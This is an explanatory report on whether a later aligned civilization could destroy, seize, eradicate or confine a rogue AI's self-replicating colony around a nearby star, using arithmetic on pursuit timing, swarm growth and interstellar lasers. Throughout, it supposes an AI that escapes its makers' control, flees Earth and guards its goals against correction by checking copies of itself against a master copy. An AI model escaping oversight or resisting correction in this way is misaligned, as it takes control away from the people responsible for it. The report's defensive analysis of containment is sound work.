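# Could a later aligned civilization dislodge a rogue AI's colony around another star?

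## What is being asked, and what would count as dislodging the colony?

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own goals against the interests of the people who made it and beyond their control. Most discussion of the danger concerns Earth, but a few writers on the far future have considered what happens if such a system gets a spacecraft to another star and builds an industry there. Shutting the AI down at home would then not be enough to stop it. If a civilization later built AI that shares or serves its values (together, the aligned side), it would face a hostile colony a few light-years away with a head start of decades or centuries. Could the aligned side destroy the colony, capture it, root it out, or at least contain it?

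Almost nobody has written on this exact question. The useful material is scattered across engineering papers on self-copying spacecraft, political science on when attack costs less than defense, and a few essays on war in space.

### From escape to late arrival

A rogue AI would first have to escape to another star, and finding the energy would not be the hard part. A one-tonne probe moving at a tenth of light speed carries about 4.5 × 10^17 joules, roughly what human civilization now uses in six hours. Engines waste a lot of energy and the probe must brake at the far end, so the total needed would be many times larger, though still small for an industry that has begun to spread into space. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's output would probably be enough to send small, very fast craft to every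 star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. The aligned side might be slow to follow because the institutions that run its AI may have no mandate beyond Earth, or may still be fighting at home.

Then comes the voyage. A light-year is the distance light covers in a year, and even the closest stars are several light-years away.

| Destination | Distance (light-years) | Voyage at 10% of light speed | Voyage at 50% of light speed | Light output (Sun = 1) |
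|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxima Centauri | 4.2 | 42 years | 8.5 years | 0.0016 |
| Alpha Centauri A and B | 4.4 | 44 years | 9 years | 2 |
| Sirius | 8.6 | 86 years | 17 years | 25 |
| Tau Ceti | 11.9 | 119 years | 24 years | 0.5 |

Nothing travels faster than light, so news and orders arrive late and weapons must be aimed using old information. This delay is called light-lag. Someone watching Tau Ceti from Earth sees it as it was twelve years ago, and a beam fired in response takes another twelve years to get there. The lag is much shorter within a planetary system. Light from the Sun takes about eight minutes to reach Earth, four hours to reach Neptune, and months to reach the distant cloud of comets.

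The colony begins with a self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds industry and copies of itself from local material. Engineers also call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the theory of self-replicating machines. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) explains that the sender has to fund only the first generation, because the mission itself produces the rest. According to *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016), the probes can use any small moon or asteroid, so anyone trying to find them all would have to search those bodies too.

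Nobody has built a self-replicating probe. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) calls the idea hypothetical and notes that earlier designs, weighing hundreds to thousands of tons, lacked a concrete system architecture. The reviews it cites identify the main difficulty as low computing power and immature AI, but a scenario with an escaped rogue AI already assumes that those problems have been solved. The hardware remains a gap, though *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022) describes in some detail how asteroid material could supply an interstellar craft. The rest of this report assumes the technology exists.

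The first factory builds more factories, and they build collectors to capture starlight. If a very large number of separate collectors orbit a star and capture much of its light, they form a Dyson swarm. While free matter and energy last, the colony's industry doubles at a regular interval, called the doubling time. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, some twenty trillion times what humanity uses, so a colony around a similar star could grow for a long time before running short. Fast growth ends at saturation, when the colony uses nearly all its star's output. The colony's maximum power therefore depends on its star. A full swarm around Proxima Centauri, a dim red dwarf, would have about one six-hundredth of the power available to an aligned civilization with a swarm around the Sun. A rogue AI planning for a fight would presumably prefer the brighter stars nearby, Alpha Centauri A and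 B.

Last, the aligned side turns up. The gap between the two arrivals is the rogue's lead.

### When does the defense have the advantage?

Political scientists use the offense-defense balance to compare how hard it is to destroy and seize with how hard it is to protect and hold. The balance can be measured by the cost ratio, which is the attacker's necessary spending divided by the defender's. A ratio above 1 means the defender can cancel a dollar's worth of the attacker's forces for less than a dollar, so the defense has the advantage. Between stars, the ratio can be calculated the same way using energy and matter instead of money.

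A favorable ratio does not make a defender safe. Suppose, for illustration, that the ratio is 10 and the colony puts 1% of its star's output into defense. The attacker then needs the equivalent of 10% of one star's output. A civilization with a hundred similar stars would need only 0.1% of its total output, while a civilization with one star would need 10%.

The ratio of resources needed for attack to those needed for defense doesn't show whether a side would do better to strike now, with the forces it already has, or wait. If the colony doubles every few years, an aligned side may have good reason to attack soon even if defense takes few resources, because the colony will be larger next year.

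People often confuse whether a technology favors the defender with whether it makes destruction easier than protection. MacAskill complains about this in a footnote to *Better Futures*, Forethought's collected essays, and gives nuclear weapons as the counterexample. They are destructive, yet they favor the defender because even a much stronger aggressor does not want to be hit by one.

### Why the first claim might be permanent

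MacAskill argues that a rogue AI's hold on a star might not be temporary, in which case the aligned civilization couldn't simply wait for it to end. If star systems are strongly defense-dominant, meaning that holding one takes far less effort and fewer resources than conquering it, the first owners could keep them indefinitely. Owners might trade or give some away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first. MacAskill considers several ways of making that first allocation, including auctions and finders keepers, which a rogue AI with a fast probe would impose without anyone's consent.

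Waiting for the colony's goals to soften also looks like a poor plan. The same essay describes how an AI set to enforce a constitution could store copies of itself in many places and reload the original to check that later versions had kept its goals. A rogue AI could do this to preserve its own goals. MacAskill allows that a society held in place by strong defenses might still change as ideas spread, even without a shift in power. That is a reasonable hope for human societies, but such change is unlikely in a colony of machines that check one another against a master copy.

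The argument depends on defense being dominant, which MacAskill assumes in the main text and does not show. In a footnote in *Better Futures*, he calls it "more likely than not", adds that he is not confident, and sketches some reasons. An attacker has to move resources across light-years, probably where the defender can see them. It cannot aim at particular targets from afar, because the defender can move them at random while the light is in transit. The defender could surround its system with dust, which is ruinous to anything arriving near light speed, or threaten to destroy its own resources so that conquest gains nothing. These reasons are sensible, but no calculation supports them, and most assume that the defender has had time to prepare, whereas a thirty-year-old colony may not yet have a dust cloud.

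The main analysis of the premise is an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025). Millidge considers beams, projectiles and invasion fleets, and finds that a prepared defender has a strong advantage. He assumes a war between two whole galaxies with roughly equal resources, both at the end of technological development.

Millidge concedes that between neighboring stars, offense and defense become "much more finely balanced", with only a small edge for the defender. He also expects that if two colonizers reach a galaxy at about the same time, short early wars may decide which of them gets it. A rogue colony with an aligned fleet a few decades behind belongs to that early period, which the essay mentions but does not analyze. We therefore should not assume that whoever takes a single star first will probably keep it, even though Rob Wiblin says this of galaxies when retelling the essay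 for the careers organization 80,000 Hours.

### Four different victories

"Dislodging" the colony could mean several things, and the aligned side might manage one of them while failing at the rest.

The most modest aim is to disable the colony's industry by breaking up the swarm and the factories to cut off its power. In principle, nobody has to go there, and a distant telescope could check the result by the drop in waste heat, though the light would take years to arrive.

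Taking the star requires much more. The aligned side must have its own collectors there and stop whatever is left of the rogue from rebuilding. This is conquest in the ordinary sense, which is what MacAskill has in mind when he says that star systems probably favor the defender.

Eradicating the colony means leaving no working replicator anywhere in the system, whether in the wreckage, under the surface of a moon or out among the comets. It is the only aim that the aligned side could never be quite sure it had achieved, because a machine that has switched itself off emits almost nothing detectable.

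Confinement means leaving the rogue AI its star but preventing any replicator from getting out and settling elsewhere. The aligned civilization could do this even against a thriving colony it could not defeat. But it would have to keep doing it indefinitely, and confinement may have failed before anyone arrives. If the colony has already sent probes onward, even destroying everything around the first star would be too late. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* collects estimates that replicating probes would take between 4 million and 300 million years to fill the galaxy, so the success of confinement depends on keeping them from the next few stars.

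Most of an apparent disagreement in the literature disappears when these aims are kept separate. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) argues that destructive power has always outrun protective power and that, at the limits of technology, it will defeat any defense. Stone points out that nuclear weapons could destroy within an hour any country on Earth, each of which took centuries to build, but they could not capture it. Stone's main example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and tear apart all matter in its way. It would destroy the colony and eventually the people who triggered it. If Stone is right about the general trend, the aligned side may find it easy to destroy the colony's industry, but this would not help it hold the star afterwards, and the rogue could use destructive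 power too.

### A broken swarm with survivors

Take a colony whose swarm the aligned side has destroyed, while a few probes sit dormant inside asteroids. Is that a win?

Destroying the colony's industry may be only a temporary setback, because whatever survives can grow back by doubling. If a millionth of the industry survives, it needs only about twenty doublings to recover. If all that survives is a single one-megawatt plant, getting back to the output of the Sun takes about 68 doublings, which is 68 years at one doubling a year and 340 years at one every five years. The survivors might grow faster than that, since the wrecked swarm would give them a large supply of refined metal. They might also grow much more slowly if the enemy is still there.

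The colony's self-replicating probes might eventually fail without an attack. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* proposes that such probes suffer an "error catastrophe", in which copying faults accumulate until the copies no longer work. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) rejects this, arguing that a design can protect the integrity of its instructions. It seems safer for an attacker to assume that the probes will keep working, particularly in a young colony whose probes are only a few copies removed from the original.

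*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* also gives a more useful condition here: expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail. The aligned side can therefore keep the colony down without finding every last machine, provided it stays in the system and destroys machines faster than they can copy themselves. Bombardment from another star offers no such assurance if no one is in the system to follow it up.

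Breaking the swarm gives the aligned side possession of the star only if its forces move in. Even then, survivors may live on whatever light and rubble those forces fail to watch. Eradication has then failed by definition, since part of the colony remains. Confinement is the greater worry, because the survivors might still launch probes. A hidden one-gigawatt plant could gather enough energy to send a one-tonne probe at a tenth of light speed in about fourteen years, ignoring losses. For a hundredth of light speed, it would need less than two months. The slower probe would take more than four centuries to cover the distance from here to Proxima, but a dormant machine can wait that long. If the aligned side only wanted to stop the rogue from using this star, it could call the campaign a success. If it wanted to keep the rogue's descendants away from every other star, the hidden survivors would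 still be a threat.

### What the answer depends on

Everything so far depends on the distance to the star, the speeds of the two sides' ships, the colony's head start and doubling time, how the two sides' technologies compare, and how many stars each holds. No one can give values for these quantities, but some of the ways they interact are already clear.

A greater distance lengthens light-lag, which makes it harder to aim from afar, but it also gives a faster pursuer more room to catch up. If the rogue probe flies to Tau Ceti at 20% of light speed and an aligned ship leaves fifty years later at 50%, the probe arrives only about fourteen years before the ship. If they fly to Proxima Centauri, which is closer, the probe arrives about thirty-seven years ahead.

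Technology could favor either side. The aligned ship leaves later and carries fifty more years of a whole civilization's research, but the colony has had time, and perhaps more power, for its own research. Millidge leaves this difference out by assuming equal galaxies. Holding more stars helps either side. If attacking takes many times the resources of defending, an attacker with several stars may be able to bear a ratio that would ruin an attacker with one.

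The size of the industry that the aligned side meets depends on how many times it doubles during the colony's head start. If the head start is fifty years and the industry doubles every twenty-five, it will be four times the size of the first factory. If it doubles every year, and matter and light don't run out, it will be about 10^15 times the size of the first factory.

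## How developed would the colony be when the aligned side arrives?

How long the colony will have been building when the aligned fleet arrives is simple arithmetic. If we measure distance d in light-years and speed v as a fraction of light speed, a voyage takes d/v years, and

lead = head start + d/v(aligned) − d/v(rogue)

where the head start is the number of years between the two launches.

Suppose a rogue probe leaves at half the speed of light for a star ten light-years away, and an aligned ship follows fifteen years later at 90% of the speed of light. The probe takes 20 years and the ship about 11, so the ship arrives about six years after it. The gap shrinks for more distant targets. At about 17 light-years the two arrive together, and beyond that the aligned ship arrives first.

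If both sides travel near light speed, the pursuer needs a far greater distance to overtake. At 99% and 99.9% of light speed, with a head start of fifty years, the pursuer catches up only after about 5,500 light-years. That could matter in a race to another galaxy, but Tau Ceti is far too close for it to help. Overtaking one probe would also not stop any others the rogue had sent elsewhere.

Because a pursuer cannot travel faster than light, the most time it can make up on the voyage is the rogue's travel time minus the time light takes to cover the same distance.

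| Destination | Rogue at 10% of light speed | Rogue at 20% | Rogue at 50% | Rogue at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxima Centauri | 38 years | 17 years | 4 years | 0.5 years |
| Sirius | 77 years | 34 years | 9 years | 1 year |
| Tau Ceti | 107 years | 48 years | 12 years | 1.3 years |

So if the rogue AI sends a fast probe to a nearby star, the aligned civilization will arrive later by roughly the length of the rogue's head start. If it needs thirty years to notice the launch, win its struggles at home and agree to go, it will find a colony close to thirty years old. It has much chance of making up time only if the rogue's probe is slow.

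### What limits the ships' speed

Energy is one limit on a pursuer's speed. Launching a kilogram at 90% of light speed instead of 50% takes about eight times as much energy and shortens the voyage by 44%. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes three and a half times as much energy and shortens the voyage by less than 1%. Past a certain speed, a pursuer does better to use its energy to launch more ships.

Light payloads are much easier to launch. Heller (2017) calculates in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* that 100 seconds of output from China's Three Gorges Dam could push one kilogram to 0.7% of light speed, or ten grams to 7%. A self-replicating machine might be nearly that small. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) assume a 30-gram replicator in *Eternity in six hours*, partly because acorns weigh as little as a gram and build large solar-powered structures. Their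 upper bound is 500 tonnes, taken from a deliberately cautious 1980 design.

The rogue benefits more from this than the aligned side does. Its probe only has to reach an empty system and start building, while the pursuer may have to bring enough to win a fight. A heavier ship flies slower for the same energy. The aligned side could also send a tiny replicator, but it would then have to build its army from scratch in a system where the rogue had been building for years.

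Dust is a hazard for both. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a probe that could survive a grenade blast. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with that much energy; at 50%, the grain would have to be about forty times heavier. For crossings between galaxies, they would send forty probes to each target at the higher speed, so that one could be expected to arrive, and two at the lower speeds. A trip to a neighboring star is roughly a billion times shorter, but space inside a galaxy contains so much more matter that they doubt the fastest intergalactic probes could leave directly from the Sun. A rogue in a hurry would presumably launch several probes at the same star.

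Braking may be the tightest limit on speed. A 20-kilogram fusion rocket could stop the 30-gram replicator from 50% of light speed, but stopping it from 80% would take a rocket of nearly 14 tonnes. A landing force traveling at 99% of light speed would need antimatter or a way to brake without a rocket.

### When should the pursuer leave?

A civilization whose engines are improving quickly has a reason to delay launching, because a newer ship might overtake one that leaves today. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calls this an incentive trap and uses a "wait calculation" to show that, under steady growth, waiting no longer helps after a definite date.

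Suppose the top speed of ships doubles every D years, and the voyage would take τ years at today's speed. Someone who waits t years before leaving needs, in total,

t + τ / 2^(t/D) years.

While ships are slow, waiting a year for faster ones shortens the voyage by more than a year. Ships arrive earliest if they leave when the voyage time has fallen to about 1.44 times D, because after that each further year of waiting saves less than a year of travel.

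Kennedy's example is Barnard's Star, six light-years away. As the spaceflight blog Centauri Dreams recounts it, the trip would take 12,000 years at 150 kilometers per second. If speeds double every century, a traveler could wait 690 years and then cross in 100, arriving after 790. The best plan by the formula is to leave slightly earlier, after about 638 years, and travel for 144. This nearly matches the 635 and 145 years that Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes from Kennedy. Leaving a century too early delays arrival by only 44 years, and leaving a century too late by only 28.

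Heller finds a much faster rate of improvement, with top speeds doubling about every 15 years between an 1804 steam locomotive and the Voyager 1 spacecraft. If that continued, no one would gain by waiting for a faster craft once a voyage took less than about 22 years. Because speed cannot keep doubling near the speed of light, Heller also models growth in the energy of each launch instead. The best launch speed is then about 20% of light speed for Alpha Centauri, 36% for Sirius and 46% for Tau Ceti. Heller warns that small changes in the assumed growth rate change the answers dramatically.

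Advanced AI could greatly change how quickly ship speeds grow. If speeds doubled every three years, Heller's equations would give a best launch speed for Alpha Centauri of about 65% of light speed. An aligned civilization in the middle of a technological boom might therefore be right to wait a few years before pursuing the rogue. For example, a ship that left in five years at 80% of light speed would reach Tau Ceti four years sooner than one that left now at 50%, but it would reach Proxima Centauri about two years later.

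In a comment on the blog, Kennedy says the calculation could be crucial when rival groups are racing for the same world, and a group that leaves at the wrong time will "end up last in the race." The rogue AI may be unable to follow this advice. If it expects to be shut down, it has to leave with whatever engines it has, and a pursuer can catch a slow early probe.

The aligned side wants to arrive early, but it also has to arrive with enough to win. Kennedy points out that a civilization able to make several launches can take advantage of their different arrival times. The aligned side could send a light ship early to watch the colony and report back, then send heavy ships when the engines are better.

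### How a colony could fill its star system

Estimates of how fast anyone could build a Dyson swarm usually start from a section of Armstrong and Sandberg's paper. The paper is mainly about settling other galaxies, using the swarm to power the launches, but the construction plan would work much the same way around a nearby star.

One proposal is to take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors. A square kilometer of solar panels on the surface would power machines that mine the planet and throw material into space. Factories in space would turn this material into collectors that orbit the Sun at about Mercury's distance. The collectors would beam power back to the mining machines, so mining would speed up as more collectors were built.

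They assume that a third of the sunlight striking a collector at Mercury becomes useful power. A tenth of that power goes into lifting material off the planet, at about nine megajoules per kilogram, and the rest goes into processing or is lost. Half the material is suitable for collectors, and turning it into working collectors in the right orbits takes five years. On these assumptions, the machines finish dismantling Mercury in 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the last four years.

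A rogue colony would need a planet like Mercury or enough asteroids. It might need much less material than Mercury contains, because Armstrong and Sandberg budget for iron half a millimeter thick but expect the actual structure to be a film about a five-hundredth as thick, stretched over a stiffer frame.

The colony also has to build that first square kilometer of collectors, which would weigh about 4,000 tonnes at the weight the plan allows. A one-tonne probe would need twelve doublings to reach that mass, and a 30-gram replicator would need 27. The time for those doublings is in addition to the 31 years.

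Heat would be a problem in the final rush. Lifting all of Mercury takes about 1.8 × 10^30 joules. If only a tenth of the energy delivered goes into lifting, the rest becomes about 1.6 × 10^31 joules of heat, most of it in the last four years. If the planet's surface had to radiate all of that away, it would reach about 13,000 degrees, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling the core. Moving most of the processing into orbit and mining many small, cold asteroids at once would help, but the last few doublings would probably still take longer than the earlier ones.

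### How fast could the colony double?

How soon the colony reaches saturation depends on its doubling time, and estimates of that differ widely. Jordan Stone, whose argument about destructive technology came up earlier, expects a full swarm around the Sun to take between 20 and 60 years. A reader asked Stone for the basis of that range, pointing out that Mercury weighs roughly 10^23 kilograms, so a colony of a million tonnes would have to grow about 10^14-fold to match it. That is 46.5 doublings, which would take about four years at one a month. Stone conceded that the range was not well justified, and suggested that advanced robots might turn asteroid material into collectors within days or weeks. In that case, scarce ingredients, such as materials for onboard computers or argon for thrusters, would be more likely to limit growth.

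In the same exchange, Stone described the five years in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan as essentially the doubling time. This mistake makes the plan look much slower than it is. On their figures, one collector supplies enough power to lift the material for another in under three days. The first batch of material takes five years to process, and in that time each working collector sends up material for more than six hundred others. Each five-year generation is therefore hundreds of times larger than the one before.

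Growing from one square kilometer to a full swarm takes about 55 doublings. Over 36 years, which allows five years after mining ends to finish the last collectors, each doubling takes about eight months. In Stone's model of a race for the Sun, a rival who starts four years late must invest about eighty times as much to catch up, which implies nearly the same doubling time. If the processing took one year instead of five and nothing else changed, the doubling time would fall to a little over two months.

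| Doubling time | From a million tonnes to the mass of Mercury | From a one-tonne probe to the mass of Mercury | Growth during a six-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1.3 years | 1.8 years | Complete |
| 1 month | 4 years | 5.5 years | Complete |
| 8 months | 31 years | 44 years | 512-fold |
| 1 year | 46 years | 66 years | 64-fold |
| 5 years | 233 years | 332 years | 2.3-fold |

With a six-year lead, the rogue AI's colony could be anything from barely larger than its first factory to a finished swarm. To narrow that range, the aligned side needs to know how fast self-copying industry can grow. Better estimates of ship speeds would not help much.

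The most careful recent work on that question concerns Earth. A reader of *The industrial explosion*, an essay on fully automated growth, objected that an economy running on solar panels cannot double in less time than the panels take to repay the energy used to make them. Damon Binder, a physicist who researches risks from AI, has since calculated the minimum doubling time. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder uses official data on what each American industry buys from the others and finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year without further breakthroughs.

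Binder's more technical *The AI industrial explosion part 4* gives a maximum growth rate equivalent to doubling in about seven months if machines do all the work and factories run at full capacity. That economy still burns oil and gas, which a colony on an asteroid wouldn't have. When Binder replaces fossil fuels with present-day solar power, the doubling time rises to about seventeen months.

Better panels could shorten the doubling time. Today's panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to last for decades outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel only needs to last about a year. Binder calculates that a stripped-down system of thin panels, wiring and storage would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it, even if the power travels 1,000 kilometers. The energy used to build the factories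 must also be recovered, and in a fast-growing economy nearly all of them are new. A plant making silicon power electronics, for example, has to run for about 150 days before the energy passing through it matches what went into building it. With the factories and delivery delays included, Binder's shortest doubling time is between ten days and a month.

Energy sets that limit, but other parts of the economy may grow more slowly. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and computer chips could hold growth back further, because they need long supply chains and are hard to analyze from basic physics. A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* expected advanced chip production to be the main bottleneck but, on reflection, doubted that it would prevent fast growth. A colony could bring chips from home, but even a large stock would not last through many doublings.

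Space also changes Binder's numbers in both directions. A collector at Mercury's distance gets about nine times the sunlight that falls on the ground at noon on Earth, with no nights or weather. But Binder's factories have Earth's ores, air and water, and can shed their heat into the air and water. A colony might also have trouble finding enough of some minor element its electronics need.

Growth could also be much slower. The 500-tonne design that Armstrong and Sandberg use as their upper bound takes 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathers fusion fuel so slowly. An aligned fleet arriving a century after such a machine would find the first copy still unfinished. Another of Stone's readers compared the gap between today's plans for space industry and a self-replicating factory to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a modern gigafactory. That is a good reason to distrust any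 date for the first Dyson swarm, but it matters less here, because a rogue AI that can send a working replicator to another star has already closed most of that gap.

For planning purposes, a doubling time between one month and about a year and a half seems reasonable. The lower end is close to Binder's energy limit, and the upper end requires little more than present industrial methods and robots to run them. At those rates, a one-tonne probe would take between five and a half and about ninety-five years to grow to the mass of Mercury.

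### What the fleet would find

Stone divides the development of a newly settled star into stages. For perhaps the first 20 years, the owner has no debris clouds or other elaborate defenses. Any fighting is between spacecraft, which Stone expects to strongly favor the attacker, and the outcome depends mostly on how much power each side has brought. In the next stage, which Stone thinks would last at least a century, the owner has a primitive Dyson swarm. After that, the owner starts removing matter from the star itself (star lifting) and eventually no longer depends on the star's natural light.

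Stone assumes that the second arrival would be only a few years behind the first, so the two sides would meet while the system was still vulnerable. That assumption fails if the rogue has a 30-year head start and a fast probe. The 20 years are a rough guess in any case, and the figure should rise or fall with the doubling time. If the colony doubled every month, a one-tonne probe could build a complete swarm in under six years. If it doubled every five years, the colony would weigh only sixteen tonnes after 20 years.

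A colony would look insignificant for most of its growth. Ten doublings before it captures all of its star's light, it captures only about 0.1%, though around a star like the Sun even this would be about twenty billion times the power humanity now uses. The aligned side would probably want to arrive well before that point. If it arrived ten doublings later than planned, the colony would be about a thousand times larger than it had prepared for. At one doubling a month, that is a ten-month delay, which could result from cruising a few percent slower than planned on a twenty-year voyage.

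Further delay hurts the aligned side much less once the colony reaches saturation than while it is still growing. A swarm that has been complete for 110 years has no more power than one that has been complete for 100. It may have stored more weapons, learned more or sent out more probes, but its size no longer doubles every year. Once both sides are using all the starlight available to them, the balance depends on how many stars each side holds and how bright they are.

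Star lifting could eventually restart the colony's growth. The Sun's entire output could lift about one Earth mass from its surface in a century, ignoring losses. A colony with enough fusion reactors could then release more than two thousand times the energy it spent on the lifting. No one has shown how to build reactors on that scale or get rid of their heat. But if Stone is right about the third stage, saturation might last only a century or two, so an aligned civilization that put off the war indefinitely could face a growing colony again.

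### What home would have built by then

The civilization the colony left behind can also grow, and it starts from a better position. Humanity's present energy use is about 44 doublings short of the Sun's full output, while a lone one-megawatt plant is 68 short. The probe also builds nothing during its flight.

In the earlier example, the rogue flies to Proxima Centauri at 20% of light speed, and an aligned fleet leaves fifty years later at 50%. The rogue's probe lands in year 21. If industry doubles once a year on both sides, home completes its swarm in about year 44, and the colony has doubled 37 times when the fleet arrives in year 58. A colony that began at one tonne would then weigh about 140 billion tonnes, roughly as much as an asteroid five kilometers across.

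A civilization with the whole output of the Sun could match that. With the losses that Armstrong and Sandberg assume for collecting power and launching probes, one day of sunlight would launch about 400 billion tonnes at half light speed. Nearly all of this would have to be fuel for braking. If the fleet used Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion rockets, a year of sunlight would deliver about 200 billion tonnes to Proxima, somewhat more than the colony's weight. So the aligned side could reach the star 37 years after the rogue AI and still have the larger force.

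The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If industry doubled once a month, the colony would be complete by about year 27, and home would have been complete long before that. The rogue would then have far less power than home if its colony were around dim Proxima, but more if it were around Alpha Centauri A and B.

Delaying departure to build a larger fleet changes little while both sides' industries are doubling at the same rate, because the force that home can send grows as fast as the colony. Once home reaches saturation, the fleet grows only by steady additions while the colony keeps doubling. If strength is proportional to mass, the best time to leave is then after about 1.44 doubling times of building up the fleet, or about seventeen months if the colony doubles once a year. The number is the same as in Kennedy's calculation because both weigh a steady gain against an exponential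 one. An attacker who needs ten times the defender's strength would still do best to leave at that time, but might still be too weak to win.

All this assumes that the aligned side controls the Sun and is willing to use it. Stone argues that anyone seeking power in space should secure the Sun first. An AI that heads straight for Alpha Centauri without a swarm behind it gets a slower launch, and a rival back home could interfere with any laser used to push or slow the probe. By this reasoning, a rogue AI that flees early has probably taken the weaker position, and may have done so because it was losing.

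Home might still fail to use its advantage. A war against the rogue could have wrecked home's industry, or its people might not want to dismantle a planet or shade the Earth. The rogue would have no such scruples about an empty system. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about why competition makes this kind of restraint hard to sustain, and a hostile colony around a nearby star would be especially urgent competition. Someone who reposted the interview objected that Binder had shown that explosive growth is possible but had said little about how likely it is. The objection seems stronger for home than for the colony, since home's inhabitants would have to agree to grow that fast.

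The aligned side could also keep helping its fleet from home after it leaves. MacAskill suggests in the Forethought essay that a small probe could build radio telescopes at its destination to receive further instructions. A fleet could use new weapon designs sent after its departure if it carried factories able to make them. The colony could receive similar help from a copy of the rogue AI still running at home, but it would have to do all its own research if the aligned side had shut down every copy there.

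## Could the colony be destroyed by weapons fired from other stars?

The aligned side might be able to attack the colony from other stars without sending a fleet, using light, charged particles, or solid objects moving at nearly the speed of light.

Millidge begins by considering weapons fired between two galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart. A laser gives no warning, because nothing travels faster than light. It can wreck anything whose position the attacker can predict, such as a planet or a Dyson swarm, but it will almost always miss a target that moves at random. A projectile can steer toward a moving target, but it travels slower than light, so the defender may see it coming and can make it miss with a small sideways push. A defender who scatters, keeps moving and watches the sky should therefore survive using far fewer resources than the attacker.

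An anonymous physics critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, accepts this conclusion but disputes many of the steps leading to it. Both sets of numbers need recalculating here, because a war between stars ten light-years apart covers a distance 250,000 times shorter than the one they were calculated for.

### How tightly can a beam focus?

Every beam spreads as it travels, because light waves fan out after passing through an opening. This is diffraction, and it sets the smallest spot a laser can make:

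spot radius ≈ 1.22 × wavelength × distance / aperture

The aperture is the width of the laser's mirror or lens, or of a phased array (a group of lasers working in step). An infrared laser with a wavelength of one micrometer needs an aperture of about 115 kilometers to make a spot 1,000 kilometers in radius ten light-years away.

A bare 115-kilometer array would do no damage, however. *The Search for Directed Intelligence* (Lubin 2016) describes square arrays that turn half the sunlight falling on them at Earth's distance from the Sun into laser light, or about 700 watts per square meter. An array 115 kilometers across would emit about nine trillion watts, nearly half the power humanity uses. The target would receive three watts per square meter, compared with the 1,361 Earth gets from the Sun.

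A wider array emits more power and also makes a smaller spot, so the intensity at the target rises with the fourth power of the width. An array 2,800 kilometers across would deliver a million watts per square meter, enough to melt most metals, to a spot about 40 kilometers in radius. It would need about 270 times the power humanity uses today, which is very little for a civilization with even a small part of a swarm around the Sun.

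Laser beams weaken greatly over interstellar distances. *Minimum Safe Distances for DE-STAR Space Lasers* (2024) puts the safe distance from Earth for a 10-kilometer, 70-billion-watt array at no less than twice the distance from Earth to the Sun. From ten light-years away, the same array would deliver a fifth of a milliwatt per square meter.

Diffraction is a serious obstacle to hitting a target in another galaxy, but much less of one between nearby stars. At ten light-years, an aperture of 385 kilometers is enough to focus a beam to a spot 300 kilometers in radius. Millidge and the critique both get the aperture needed between galaxies wrong, but their errors don't affect this case. Millidge expects apertures thousands of kilometers wide to hit a region a few hundred kilometers across, but at that distance a 1,000-kilometer aperture would make a spot 29 million kilometers in radius. The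 critique catches this mistake but gives the required aperture as 10^14 to 10^15 meters. By the diffraction formula, a spot 300 kilometers in radius needs about 10^11 meters, roughly two-thirds of an AU. An aperture of 10^14 meters would make a spot only 300 meters in radius, so the critique's figure may come from confusing meters with kilometers.

Lasers firing from several stars don't have to coordinate, because the heat they deliver adds up. This answers the critique's other objection, that lasers spread across a galaxy could not coordinate during a battle because signals between them would take too long. Within a single 2,800-kilometer array, light crosses from one side to the other in about nine milliseconds.

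The most detailed example of a beam between stars comes from a popular video. Kurzgesagt's *Sources*, the notes behind it, describe hostile aliens 42 light-years away who turn 1% of their star's output into a laser. Their phased array is a million kilometers wide, and the beam burns the exposed half of Earth with the intensity of about three million Suns. The notes don't account for gaps in the array. An array with gaps produces a spot just as narrow as a full array of the same width, but the fraction of the power that reaches the spot is only about the fraction of the array that lasers fill. Collectors scattered over a million kilometers would therefore waste most of their beam.

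Kurzgesagt also considers a beam of electrons, each carrying 10^20 electronvolts, which would travel so close to light speed that time dilation would leave them almost no time to spread. This leaves out the galaxy's magnetic field. At typical field strength, the electrons would radiate away most of their energy within about five days, so they could not reach another star as a weapon. The beam is also supposed to kill by damaging DNA, which a colony of machines would not have.

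### Firing at where the target used to be

An attacker ten light-years away has to aim its beam at where a collector will be twenty years after the latest picture of it, because light takes ten years to travel each way. If the collector changes its speed by one meter per second just after the light for that picture leaves, and then drifts in a straight line, the beam misses by about 630,000 kilometers. An orbit can make the error larger. A push of one meter per second along an orbit like Earth's changes how long the collector takes to complete each orbit, and after twenty years it is about 1.9 million kilometers along its path from where it would have been.

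The star also moves. At a sideways speed of 20 kilometers per second, it covers about 84 AU in twenty years, and the attacker has to aim that far ahead of it. *The Local Galactic Transient Survey Applied to an Optical Search* (2025), which looks for laser signals from other civilizations, finds a typical spot size of about 10 AU and stresses that a sender would need to know the stars' motions precisely. To keep a 1,000-kilometer spot on target, the attacker would have to know the star's sideways speed to within about 1.6 millimeters per second. Because stars move steadily, the attacker could probably measure the speed that precisely over decades with large telescopes. Such measurements would not let the attacker predict the path of a collector that fires its thrusters at random.

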